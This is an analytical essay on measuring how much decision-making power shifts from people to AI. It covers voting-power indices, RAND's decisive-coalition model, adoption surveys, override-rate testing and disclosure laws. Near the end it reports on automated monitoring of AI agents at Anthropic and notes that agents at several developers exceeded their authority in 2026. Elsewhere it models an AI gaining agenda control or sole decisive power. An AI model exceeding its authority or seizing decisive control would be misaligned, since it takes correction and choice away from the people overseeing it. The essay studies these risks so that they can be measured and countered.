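Sales are a poor guide to most of the influence that people might lose. Courts and armies have no sales, and a company whose AI model drafts a country's laws might earn very little from that work. Hulten's formula also describes small changes in productivity, and it would give little weight to the supplier of a cheap control chip that a robot factory could not run without. Causing a third of the fluctuations in output is also different from having a third of the control over society, because a firm can cause a recession that nobody in it wanted.

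### Weights from ownership

A company's sales are also a poor guide to who directs it. Suppose a fund owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a bank. The fund has a claim to only 36 per cent of the bank's profits, but it can outvote everyone else at the holding company, which can do the same at the bank. Rungi, Morrison and Pammolli (2018), in *Global Ownership and Hierarchies of Firms*, separate claims on profits from control rights in data on 53.5 million companies. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) notes that traditional measures of market concentration miss this kind of control, which comes from an owner's place in a chain of owners.

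Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011) made the best-known attempt to measure such control worldwide in *The network of global corporate control*. They used 2007 data to trace the owners of 43,060 transnational corporations through about a million ownership ties. Under their main rule, a shareholder with more than half of a company's shares has full control of it. If nobody has a majority, each shareholder's control is proportional to its shares. They then added up the revenue of all the companies that each shareholder controlled, directly or through other companies, and corrected for companies that own one another.

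They found that 737 shareholders held 80 per cent of the control over the corporations' revenue. A group of 147 corporations, within a core of companies that mostly owned one another, held nearly 40 per cent. About three-quarters of the core were financial institutions. Control was much more concentrated than revenue. The top 0.61 per cent of shareholders and companies held 80 per cent of the control, while the top 4.35 per cent accounted for 80 per cent of the revenue. If the 10 deep adopters among the 1,000 organisations had 80 per cent of the influence, the weighted average would rise to 0.50.

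The main weakness is that Vitali and colleagues measure the control shareholders could exercise, not the control they do exercise. A fund that holds shares for millions of savers may never try to change how a company is run. Vitali and colleagues reply that there is evidence of financial institutions seeking control, and that the top shareholders are at least in a position to exert it. The funds in the core also do not all want the same things, and the paper acknowledges that no study had shown the core acting as a bloc. The results held up under three rules for inferring control from ownership, but all three start from shareholdings, so they miss the power of managers, regulators and, in Germany, the employees who elect part of the board.

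When ownership weights are applied to AI, the weight and the depth score also have to concern the same decisions. A fund might let AI carry out nearly all its trades while its staff decide how to vote its shares. Multiplying the fund's control over companies by the depth of its automated trading would give a high number, even though AI would not control those companies.

### Weights from votes

When a group decides by voting, a member's share of the votes can differ greatly from its power. Suppose three members have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs 51. Any two of them can pass it, so the member with 2 votes is as powerful as the others. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) describes how researchers use power indices to measure influence in such cases, and notes that no single index suits every purpose.

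The Shapley–Shubik index is based on every possible order in which members could join a proposal one at a time. In each order, the pivotal member is the one whose votes bring the total up to the required number. A member's index is the share of orders in which it is pivotal.

Suppose a committee has five seats, with 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes. A majority is five of the eight votes. The committee gives the 4-vote seat to an AI system, and people keep the other four seats.

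The automated member is pivotal if it joins second, third, fourth or fifth, because the members before it have between 1 and 4 votes in total and its own 4 votes bring the total to at least 5. If it joins first, its 4 votes are not enough. It is therefore pivotal in four of the five positions, so its index is 80 per cent. Each of the four people has an index of 5 per cent.

An index proposed by Dan Felsenthal gives a different result. It assumes that only the smallest winning groups form, because their members share the rewards with fewer people. In this committee, each such group has the automated member and one person. If the two share power equally, the automated member has 50 per cent of it.

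| Measure | The automated member's result |
|---|---|
| Share of members | 20% |
| Share of votes | 50% |
| Felsenthal index | 50% |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 80% |
| Can it block a proposal alone? | Yes |
| Can it pass a proposal alone? | No |

Since the automated member has a depth of 1 and the others 0, the committee's weighted average depth could be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, depending on the weights. The Shapley–Shubik figure is 0.8 because the AI system needs only one of the four people to support its proposal, so they can stop it only if all four refuse.

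Every smallest winning group still includes a human, so the committee never acts without the consent of at least one person. But the people also cannot pass anything without the AI system's vote, because together they have only four votes.

Power indices depend on assumptions about which groups are likely to form. *Power measures derived from the sequential query process* (2012) calculates a member's chance of being critical to a winning group under a particular model of how such groups form. The Shapley–Shubik index treats every order in which members could join as equally likely. If the four people always voted together against the AI system, it could in practice only block their proposals.

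### RAND's model of human agency

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) make the most direct attempt to measure gradual disempowerment in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They also build on voting theory, using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

Their model is based on decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to settle a collective choice. In the committee, the AI system and any one person form a decisive coalition. This coalition is minimal because it would stop being decisive if either member left. In these terms, the narrow hypothesis is that a few pivotal institutions form a decisive coalition for important public choices, so AI needs to take over only their decisions.

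Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The first is the distribution of decisive coalitions, which shows how widely decision-making power is spread. In the committee, 15 of the 32 possible groups (counting the empty one) can pass a proposal, and all 15 include the AI system. The second is the size of the minimal coalitions, which is two there. The third is their composition, which is the AI system and one person.

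They also describe three ways AI can reduce human agency. One is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions. If the committee abolished one of the human seats, seven votes would remain and a majority would be four. The automated member could then pass anything alone with the four votes it already had.

In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. If a second AI system took over one of the small seats, the two would have five votes together. They could outvote the three remaining people whenever they agreed, even though the share of automated members would have risen only from 20 to 40 per cent.

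AI agenda control is harder to see, because an AI system can shape a decision without a vote by selecting which options people consider. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the research, Boudreaux explains that people would not know about the options the system had left out.

Ordinary power indices would miss this, but they can include the AI system as a member whose consent every proposal needs. Suppose five people with one vote each choose a hospital site by majority from a shortlist that an AI system prepares. A site wins only if the system shortlists it and at least three people support it. If the six participants join in random order, the system is decisive whenever it joins fourth, fifth or sixth, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 50 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for each person. This assumes that people cannot add sites to the shortlist. If they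 can, the system loses its veto, but it may keep much of its influence when people rarely add sites.

Moon and Boudreaux identify a terminal state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The committee would reach this state if the automated member had five votes instead of four. Its share of the votes would rise only from 50 to 56 per cent, but its Shapley–Shubik index would rise from 80 to 100, and nobody else's vote would matter. The number of groups that could pass a proposal would rise only from 15 to 16. People can therefore lose all their remaining influence at once when a common measure of adoption rises only slightly.

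The terminal state can occur without AI being in charge. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), which studies how to combine the beliefs of several agents, shows that a decisive coalition with only one member is a dictator. That member could be a human, in which case the country is a human dictatorship. A committee that requires unanimity also has only one minimal decisive coalition, but it includes everybody, and each member has a veto. We therefore need to know who belongs to the coalition to tell whether people have lost their influence.

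The model also accounts for only part of why the loss might be permanent. In the interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons: AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions would be costly and complex. The first follows from the terminal state if "all choices" include changes to the decision rules. The other two depend on facts about skills and costs that the model's coalition structure does not include.

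### What RAND recommends

Moon and Boudreaux note that current tests of AI systems cover capabilities, safety and alignment, but not how a system changes human decision-making. They recommend tests that would show when AI reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or controls which options people see. They also want organisations and governments to track the human composition of these coalitions over time, because each change may look harmless on its own. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess such effects when a new model comes out.

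Another recommendation is to consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. The effect of such a rule would depend heavily on its wording. The committee would satisfy a rule that every decisive coalition must include a human, yet its human members could not vote to take back the automated seat, because they have four votes and need five.

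A stronger rule would also require that some all-human group can pass a proposal. The committee could meet this rule by cutting the automated member's votes from four to three. A majority would then be four of the seven votes, which the people could reach by voting together. The automated member would still have a Shapley–Shubik index of 60 per cent, but it could no longer stop the people from removing it.

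Having enough votes would not help if nobody knew how to do the automated member's job. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations also test whether they could restore human decision-making. Restoring it would require them to have kept the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and procedures for deliberation.

Moon and Boudreaux say that their metrics apply to a wide variety of decision-making processes. This claim is most convincing for bodies with a known membership and a written decision rule, such as a central bank's rate-setting committee. An economy has neither, so researchers would first have to decide who counts as a member and which groups can settle what, even though that is much of what they were trying to find out.

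### Influence over what?

None of these measures captures influence in general. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human agency as a single number between 0 and 1, and treats the chance that people keep or recover their agency as a separate quantity. This separation is useful because people could have little influence today but a good chance of regaining it. However, the paper offers its number only as conceptual shorthand. To calculate it for a real country, someone would have to decide how much weight to give influence over wages relative to influence over the army, and there is no agreed way to do this.

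A measure can also leave out the kind of influence that people are losing. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that AI systems measure human power by people's ability to achieve their goals, but it does not investigate their ability to influence what others can achieve. Such a measure could rise if AI made people richer, even while they lost their say over laws and armies.

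Weights also change as organisations adopt AI. Suppose the 10 deep adopters increase their share of influence from 50 to 70 per cent, perhaps because AI helps them outgrow their rivals, and their adoption from 0.6 to 0.7, while the other 990 stay at 0.1. The weighted average rises from 0.35 to 0.52, an increase of 0.17. With the old weights, it would have risen by only 0.05. The other 0.12 comes from influence moving towards organisations that already relied heavily on AI. A plain average would rise by just 0.001.

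Publishing the figure with both old and new weights would separate the two effects. But neither version would show influence that had moved to an AI supplier. If three lenders, each with a fifth of the market, bought their credit decisions from the same developer, each would be assigned 20 per cent of the influence, even though 60 per cent of loan decisions would come from one developer's model.

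## What do adoption statistics show, and what should be measured as well?

Calculating average AI adoption weighted by influence requires a score for how deeply each organisation has adopted AI, and no large survey provides one. Statistical agencies mostly ask firms whether they use AI at all. Even the share that say yes depends heavily on how the question is worded and who answers it.

### The US Census Bureau's survey

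The main US source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year and contacts a sixth of them every two weeks. From November 2025 until October 2026, the Bureau asked about the previous two weeks: "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in any of its business functions?" The truthful answer would be yes both for a shop whose owner used a chatbot once in those two weeks to write an advert and for a bank that used AI to approve every loan.

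*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a copy of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts AI use at 24.6 per cent of businesses for 21 September to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3 per cent in the first half of November 2025.

Earlier figures are not comparable, because the Census Bureau used to ask only about AI use "in producing goods or services". Under that wording, the adoption rate rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). When the Bureau broadened the question to include marketing, accounting and other office work, the rate immediately jumped to about 17 per cent. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* supports the change, but reports that a Census economist opposed it because it ended the comparison with 2023–2025.

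The Bureau changed the wording again for answers collected from 19 October 2026. An executive order led it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and it added a note giving the old name (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share of firms answering "do not know" then rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, though nobody has shown that the new name caused this. The share answering yes was 24.2 per cent in the first survey with the new wording and 25.0 per cent in the next.

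The survey leaves out several institutions that matter greatly to the disempowerment argument. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), it excludes public administration, which covers legislatures, courts, police forces and the military. It also excludes the central bank, the Postal Service, railways, farms, religious organisations, private households, and investment funds and trusts. Large banks, AI developers and platform companies are eligible, but the Bureau keeps individual answers confidential.

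Participation in the survey is voluntary. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a longer set of AI questions that the Bureau added between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses responded, a response rate of roughly 10 per cent. The Bureau corrects for differences in response by size, but its largest size class starts at 20 employees, so the correction would not help if very large companies with deep AI adoption were less likely to respond than other firms in that class. The Bureau also selects businesses by tax number, so a company with several can appear more than once (Census Bureau, *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*).

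### Why other surveys give different rates

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of US firms but provide 56 per cent of jobs. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32 per cent when weighted by employment. The weighted figure is higher because firms with more staff were more likely to use AI.

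Other surveys find much more use. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of senior executives in November 2025 found that firms that had adopted AI employed about 78 per cent of the workforce. In another survey that month, 41 per cent of workers said they used generative AI at work, but only 12 per cent had used it daily in the previous week.

The Census Bureau puts AI adoption at 18 per cent and the Atlanta Fed puts it at 78 per cent. Allen thinks the gap comes mainly from how the surveys sample and weight firms. That seems doubtful, because the Census Bureau's own employment-weighted rate is 32 per cent, which closes only 14 of the 60 points. Much of the rest probably comes from how the questions are worded, who answers them and which firms choose to take part. Allen also mentions that executives may feel pressure to report using AI.

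The main European survey, which Eurostat coordinates, asks firms with at least ten employees whether they use any of eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation. In 2025, 20 per cent of these firms in the European Union used at least one, as did 55 per cent of those with 250 employees or more.

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows how much measured adoption depends on the survey question. Among EU firms that use AI, 35 per cent use it for marketing and sales but only 21 per cent for production. The St. Louis Fed's economists applied the European relationship between production use and any use to early 2025 US data, and predicted that 34 per cent of US firms used AI for some purpose. When the Census Bureau broadened its question, it found 17 per cent. One possible reason for the gap is that the EU survey lists specific technologies,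 which may remind people of uses that a general question does not. The US and EU rates are therefore a poor guide to which economy has adopted more AI.

The consulting firm McKinsey comes closer to measuring how deeply companies use AI. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, it reports that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax was 37 per cent, roughly the same as a year earlier. A company that scales agents has probably begun to rely on them, but the agents may still need a person's approval at every step.

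| Survey or data | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, by firm | 24.6% in early October 2026 | Any use in two weeks |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | 32% in winter 2025–26 | Any use, giving large employers more weight |
| Eurostat | 20% of EU firms with 10 or more staff in 2025 | Use of any listed technology |
| Atlanta Fed, weighted by employment | 78% in November 2025 | Use, as executives report it |
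| US workers | 41% in November 2025; 12% daily | Personal use at work |
| Ramp | Payments for AI products | Spending, which misses free tools |
| McKinsey, large companies | 40% scaling agents in August 2026 | Probably reliance, as companies report it |

None of these measures delegation.

### Trivial use and hidden depth

Adoption rates include firms for which AI makes almost no difference. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

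The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports an even wider gap. In a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 alumni of the bank's programme for small businesses, 86 per cent used AI, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Owners who join such a programme may be unusually keen on new technology, so the 86 per cent doesn't describe small businesses in general. The gap is still informative because the same people answered both questions.

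Answers to the Census Bureau's additional questions also suggest that most use is limited. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 per cent of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds of AI-using firms use it only to help people with their tasks. Of the firms that have used AI to replace tasks, 71 per cent have replaced only a small number.

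The same surveys can miss deep adoption. A bank that already uses AI will answer yes both before and after it hands its last loan decisions to a model, so the adoption rate does not change. Respondents may also overlook older systems. The Census Bureau counts predictive analytics and decision-making systems as AI, but it did not list them among the examples in the question until October 2026. Someone who thinks of AI as chatbots could easily leave out a credit-scoring model that their bank has used for twenty years.

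### Do larger firms delegate more?

Larger firms are more likely to use AI. Averaged over the six Census surveys to 4 October 2026, the rate was 40.7 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees and 33.5 per cent among those with 100 to 249, according to Willison. It was 21.1 per cent among firms with five to nine employees and slightly higher, at 23.3 per cent, among the smallest. Use also varies by industry. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives rates for early May of 39.7 per cent in the information sector and 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance, but only about 14 per cent in retail. Bonney and colleagues found rates of 50 to 60 per cent among very large firms in information, finance and professional services.

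A higher adoption rate among large firms doesn't necessarily mean that they use AI more deeply. As Allen points out, a firm with more employees and operations has more chances to answer yes. Suppose each employee has a 1 per cent chance of using AI in a given fortnight, independently of the others. At least one person would use it in 4 per cent of firms with four employees and in 92 per cent of firms with 250, even though employees in both are equally likely to use it. The reported gap between small and large firms is much narrower, perhaps because firms don't count every casual use or don't know about it.

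Job advertisements that mention AI are similarly concentrated. Indeed Hiring Lab found that in late 2025 about one company in twenty had at least one such posting, and that 1 per cent of companies accounted for almost 90 per cent of them. But the largest employers post more jobs of every kind, and a company that hires AI engineers may be building a product for others to use.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7 per cent of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had not affected their total employment in the previous six months, and Tabarrok notes that the answers were similar across firm sizes. If large firms had delegated much more work to AI than small ones, they might have reported more changes in employment. But the answers are only weak evidence against delegation, because a lender can let a model approve or reject loan applications and move the staff to other work.

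Bonney and colleagues find that firms that use AI in more functions and invest more in it are more likely to report job cuts, whatever their size. McKinsey's figures for agents suggest that large companies are becoming more reliant on AI, but these surveys don't show that large firms let AI make a greater share of their decisions.

Within organisations, people with more authority use AI more often. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 US employees, surveyed from 2023 to early 2026. By the end, a little over 40 per cent of senior leaders used AI at least several times a week, compared with a little over 20 per cent of employees who managed nobody. Federal workers, whom the Census Bureau's business survey leaves out, had closed much of the gap in AI use with the private sector. These findings matter to the hypothesis that a few institutions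 are enough, since senior staff decide more. But frequency of use doesn't show how much AI influences those decisions, because a director who only asks a chatbot to shorten her emails every morning also counts as a frequent user.

### What individual users hand over

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to study what people hand over to it. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. The other two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

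Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered in a situation if the person's beliefs about it are inaccurate, or if their judgements or actions do not reflect their own values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into putting economic growth ahead of conservation, or write a public comment for them that does not express their view.

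Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a tool that protects users' privacy, to rate conversations for their potential to cause each kind of distortion. They could rarely tell whether the harm had actually happened, because a transcript seldom shows what a person believed beforehand or did next. The most common severe form, the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which they treat as raising the risk of disempowerment but not as disempowerment itself. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

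Some users asked for word-for-word romantic messages, apparently sent them and returned for the next instruction. A few later regretted messages they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Such conversations also became more common among those rated between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kinds of people submitting ratings may have changed.

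Even at a rate below one in a thousand, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have up to 100,000 severe cases daily. But the rate does not measure how much institutions have delegated to AI. The sample gives a teenager's conversation about a breakup the same weight as a minister's about a new law, and it leaves out automated systems inside companies. Sharma and colleagues also count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to understand the world or act on their values. An institution that wants to take back a function needs other skills too.

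Individual use of AI could affect institutions through competition. Teams of people and AI assistants may outcompete people working without AI before AI can replace the teams entirely. If these teams win because their work is cheaper or faster, even though it reflects their members' values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people still appear to be doing it.

### What could be measured inside an institution?

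Kulveit and colleagues propose several ways to measure AI's role across whole societies. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and the share of large corporate decisions that AI makes. They would also track how much of the culture people consume comes from AI, and how far lawmaking depends on AI. Somebody would have to collect many of these figures inside individual institutions.

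An institution could begin by listing its important decisions and recording which ones it has delegated to AI. The result would depend on what it counts. Suppose a lender approves 9,500 loans of $2,000 and 500 mortgages of $400,000 in a month, and lets AI decide only the small loans. AI makes 95 per cent of the decisions, but these account for less than 9 per cent of the money. The lender could report whichever figure looked better, so it should publish both. It should also count the decisions that set rules for others. If AI sets the minimum credit score, people may have little influence over who gets a loan, even if they approve each one.

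Where people review AI decisions, the institution could compare the time reviewers have with the time they need. In the earlier example, an officer had 400 files to approve in an eight-hour day. If careful review takes six minutes per file, those files need 40 hours, so she can review at most a fifth of them carefully. Logs could also record whether she opens the bank statements before approving, although opening a document does not prove that she read it.

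A restoration drill would measure reversibility directly. For a few days, the institution would have staff perform a function without AI and record how many cases they completed and how many they got wrong. If a lender normally handles 1,000 applications a day but its staff can handle only 150 without AI, it could restore 15 per cent of its capacity at short notice. Annual drills could show whether that figure was falling as experienced staff retired.

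Some functions are too dangerous to run this way, but a hospital could have doctors assess a sample of scans without AI while the system continued to read all of them. A drill would also miss some obstacles to taking a function back permanently, such as losing customers to a rival. It would still give better evidence that people can take over than a written promise would, and it would be one way to carry out the test that Moon and Boudreaux recommend.

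### Why a low override rate can mislead

The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that people reject or change. It is cheap to calculate from approval logs, but the same rate can come from very different situations:

| Per 10,000 recommendations | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations | 100 | 900 |
| Share of them that officers catch | 90% | 10% |
| Overrides | 90 | 90 |
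| Bad decisions that take effect | 10 | 810 |

Lender A has a good system and attentive officers, while at Lender B the officers' approval is little more than a formality. If officers never reject a good recommendation, both lenders have an override rate of 0.9 per cent.

Write e for the share of recommendations that are bad, c for the share of bad ones that officers catch, and f for the share of good ones that they wrongly reject. The override rate is then:

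Override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

If officers start rejecting the system's recommendations more often, the rejection rate alone does not show whether the system got worse, the officers became more careful, or they began rejecting good recommendations.

Planting bad recommendations among the real ones distinguishes the two lenders because it measures the catch rate, c. If each lender planted 100, A's officers would catch about 90 and B's about 10. Each lender could then estimate how many real errors its system makes by dividing the number of correct overrides by the catch rate. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by projecting false images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags.

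The planted errors must be about as hard to spot as real ones. Officers who notice an applicant's age listed as 300 might still miss an income that is plausible but too high. The lender also needs to plant enough errors to measure the catch rate precisely. If officers catch 45 out of 50, their true catch rate is probably between about 78 and 97 per cent. The lender must also stop the planted decisions from reaching customers, even when officers miss the errors.

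Another test would uncover errors that nobody thought to plant. A second officer decides a random sample of real cases without seeing the system's recommendation, and an experienced reviewer examines the disagreements. This test costs more, and the second officer can be wrong too.

The lender should also find out how much harder it is for an officer to override the AI than to agree with it. If agreeing takes one click but disagreeing requires a written explanation and a manager's signature, even an officer who notices an error may let it through.

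### Choosing which institutions to measure

Drills and planted errors are expensive, so it makes sense to start with pivotal institutions. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, faces a similar problem and scores large banks to identify those whose failure would most damage the world's financial system.

The score has five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border activity, connections to other financial institutions, complexity, and how hard the bank's services would be to replace. Most categories combine several indicators. For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample of large banks and multiplies by 10,000, so a bank with 2 per cent of the total scores 200. It then averages the category scores. A bank that scores at least 130 normally has to hold extra capital, and supervisors can use their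 judgement to add a bank that scores lower.

Suppose a bank scores 200 for size, 100 for cross-border activity, 150 for connections, 50 for complexity and 900 for how hard it would be to replace, because it handles a large share of the world's payments. The plain average is 280. But the Committee caps the last category at 500 to keep it from dominating the result, so the official score is 200. The lower score would reduce the bank's extra capital requirement.

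The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do, but not how likely the bank is to fail. AI regulators could likewise use a score to decide which institutions to examine, then separately measure how deeply each has adopted AI. Otherwise an institution might escape scrutiny by claiming that it barely used AI.

The categories would have to change for AI. They could be the three tests for a pivotal institution (reach, difficulty of replacement and effect on rules), plus the number of other organisations that depend on its systems. A small company could score highly on the last measure if it supplied credit models to many lenders. Equal weights are easy to understand, but no theory shows that they are correct. A regulator should check whether the same institutions rank highest with other weights.

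Banks have also lowered their scores by reducing their activity around reporting dates, so in 2024 the Committee consulted on using averages over the year for some indicators. An institution that reported its AI adoption only once a year could similarly bring in extra human reviewers around the reporting date to appear less reliant on AI.

### What laws already require

Several laws require institutions to disclose part of this information, but often only to regulators or to the person affected.

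The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring public override rates. It requires most online platforms to publish reports on how they use automated tools to moderate content, including indicators of accuracy and possible error rates. Platforms must also report how many decisions they reversed after users complained. Users don't complain about every mistake, so this figure can understate how often the tools are wrong. The figure also provides little information about how a platform ranks the posts it leaves up.

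The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to know when an organisation makes a significant decision about them entirely by automated means, and to get meaningful information about the logic behind it. An organisation might try to avoid this by having a person nominally approve the decision. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

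The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them and to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. Auditors could use these logs to study overrides, but the Act does not require organisations to publish override rates. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028.

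The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, comes closest to requiring drills in returning work from AI to people. Firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and have tested plans for leaving contracts that support critical functions. This covers AI that a bank buys, but the bank can comply by switching to another supplier's AI, without returning any work to people.

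California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, but not to report what share of their decision-making or research AI does. Federal agencies must publish inventories of how they use AI, which partly makes up for the Census Bureau leaving government out. The inventories list uses but not how often officials overrule the systems, and the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish them.

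## How much do frontier AI developers rely on AI, and how much does everyone else rely on them?

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does, though California does not require them to. Frontier developers like these may be pivotal because automating their research could speed up AI progress for everyone, and because their models are used in banks, ministries and software companies, where a flaw in one model can cause the same mistake in thousands of places.

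### How much of the research does AI do?

In September 2026, Anthropic released an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads" (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*). Anthropic says leading means completing most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*). Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but did none of the work fully autonomously.

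Anthropic also gives a figure of about 90 per cent for collaboration. This probably includes the work Claude leads, since Mint reports that AI either collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of the work. Claude would then lead about a quarter and collaborate on roughly two-thirds. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* presents collaboration as a separate category, but the two shares would then add up to more than 100 per cent.

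Anthropic used its own models to rate Slack messages and other internal records for the index. These records can mislead because they may leave out human help. For example, an engineer might write that Claude fixed a bug without mentioning that a colleague had already told her where to look. The index also doesn't measure how carefully people supervise the work that Claude leads, so some of their approval could be a formality.

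AI does most of the monitoring too. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. The monitor's low blocking rate doesn't measure how many violations it misses. Agents at several developers exceeded their authority during 2026, so missed violations are a practical concern.

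Claude writes most of Anthropic's code but leads a smaller share of its research. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. People probably wrote only part of the remainder, because Anthropic's method misses some of Claude's code and other software generates some of the rest. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

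An engineer who lets Claude write the code can still decide what the code should do and check the result, but checking takes time. The Russian article *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) reports an estimate from an internal Anthropic study in October that reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take some teams more than half their working week. Claude now reviews every proposed change too, and Anthropic estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Human reviewers had missed those bugs, so Claude is a useful addition to human review, but this doesn't show that it could replace human reviewers.

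OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over six months, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

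Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic now work more hours than people do. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human work. At Anthropic, the agents that employees directed worked six times as many hours as the employees, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. These figures count running time, so six hours spent on a failed approach add as much to the total as six hours spent solving the problem.

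Anthropic seems to rely on AI to write code more than most other organisations that develop software. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AI wrote 70 to 90 per cent of Anthropic's code, compared with about 30 per cent of Microsoft's in April 2025. A study in *Science* found that AI wrote about 29 per cent of the Python functions that US programmers uploaded to GitHub, a website for sharing code. The dates and methods differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest a real difference in how much these organisations rely on AI.

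Anthropic may also find it harder to return work from AI to people as it employs proportionally fewer junior staff. Junior employees fell from 27 per cent of its technical hires in January 2025 to 9 per cent in June 2026, and from 21 to 14 per cent of its technical staff over a year. The company was growing and reorganising at the same time, so AI may not be the main cause. Experienced engineers could take work back now, but with fewer juniors, fewer people are learning to replace them. At OpenAI, researchers increasingly ask agents for technical help instead of their colleagues. One team no longer holds sessions to answer questions.

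### Who chooses what to research?

If people still decide which problems to work on and which results to trust, they may control the research even though AI writes nearly all the code. Both companies claim that people still make these decisions.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude is told to speed up the code that trains a small model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These speedups depend heavily on how inefficient the original code is, so they don't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

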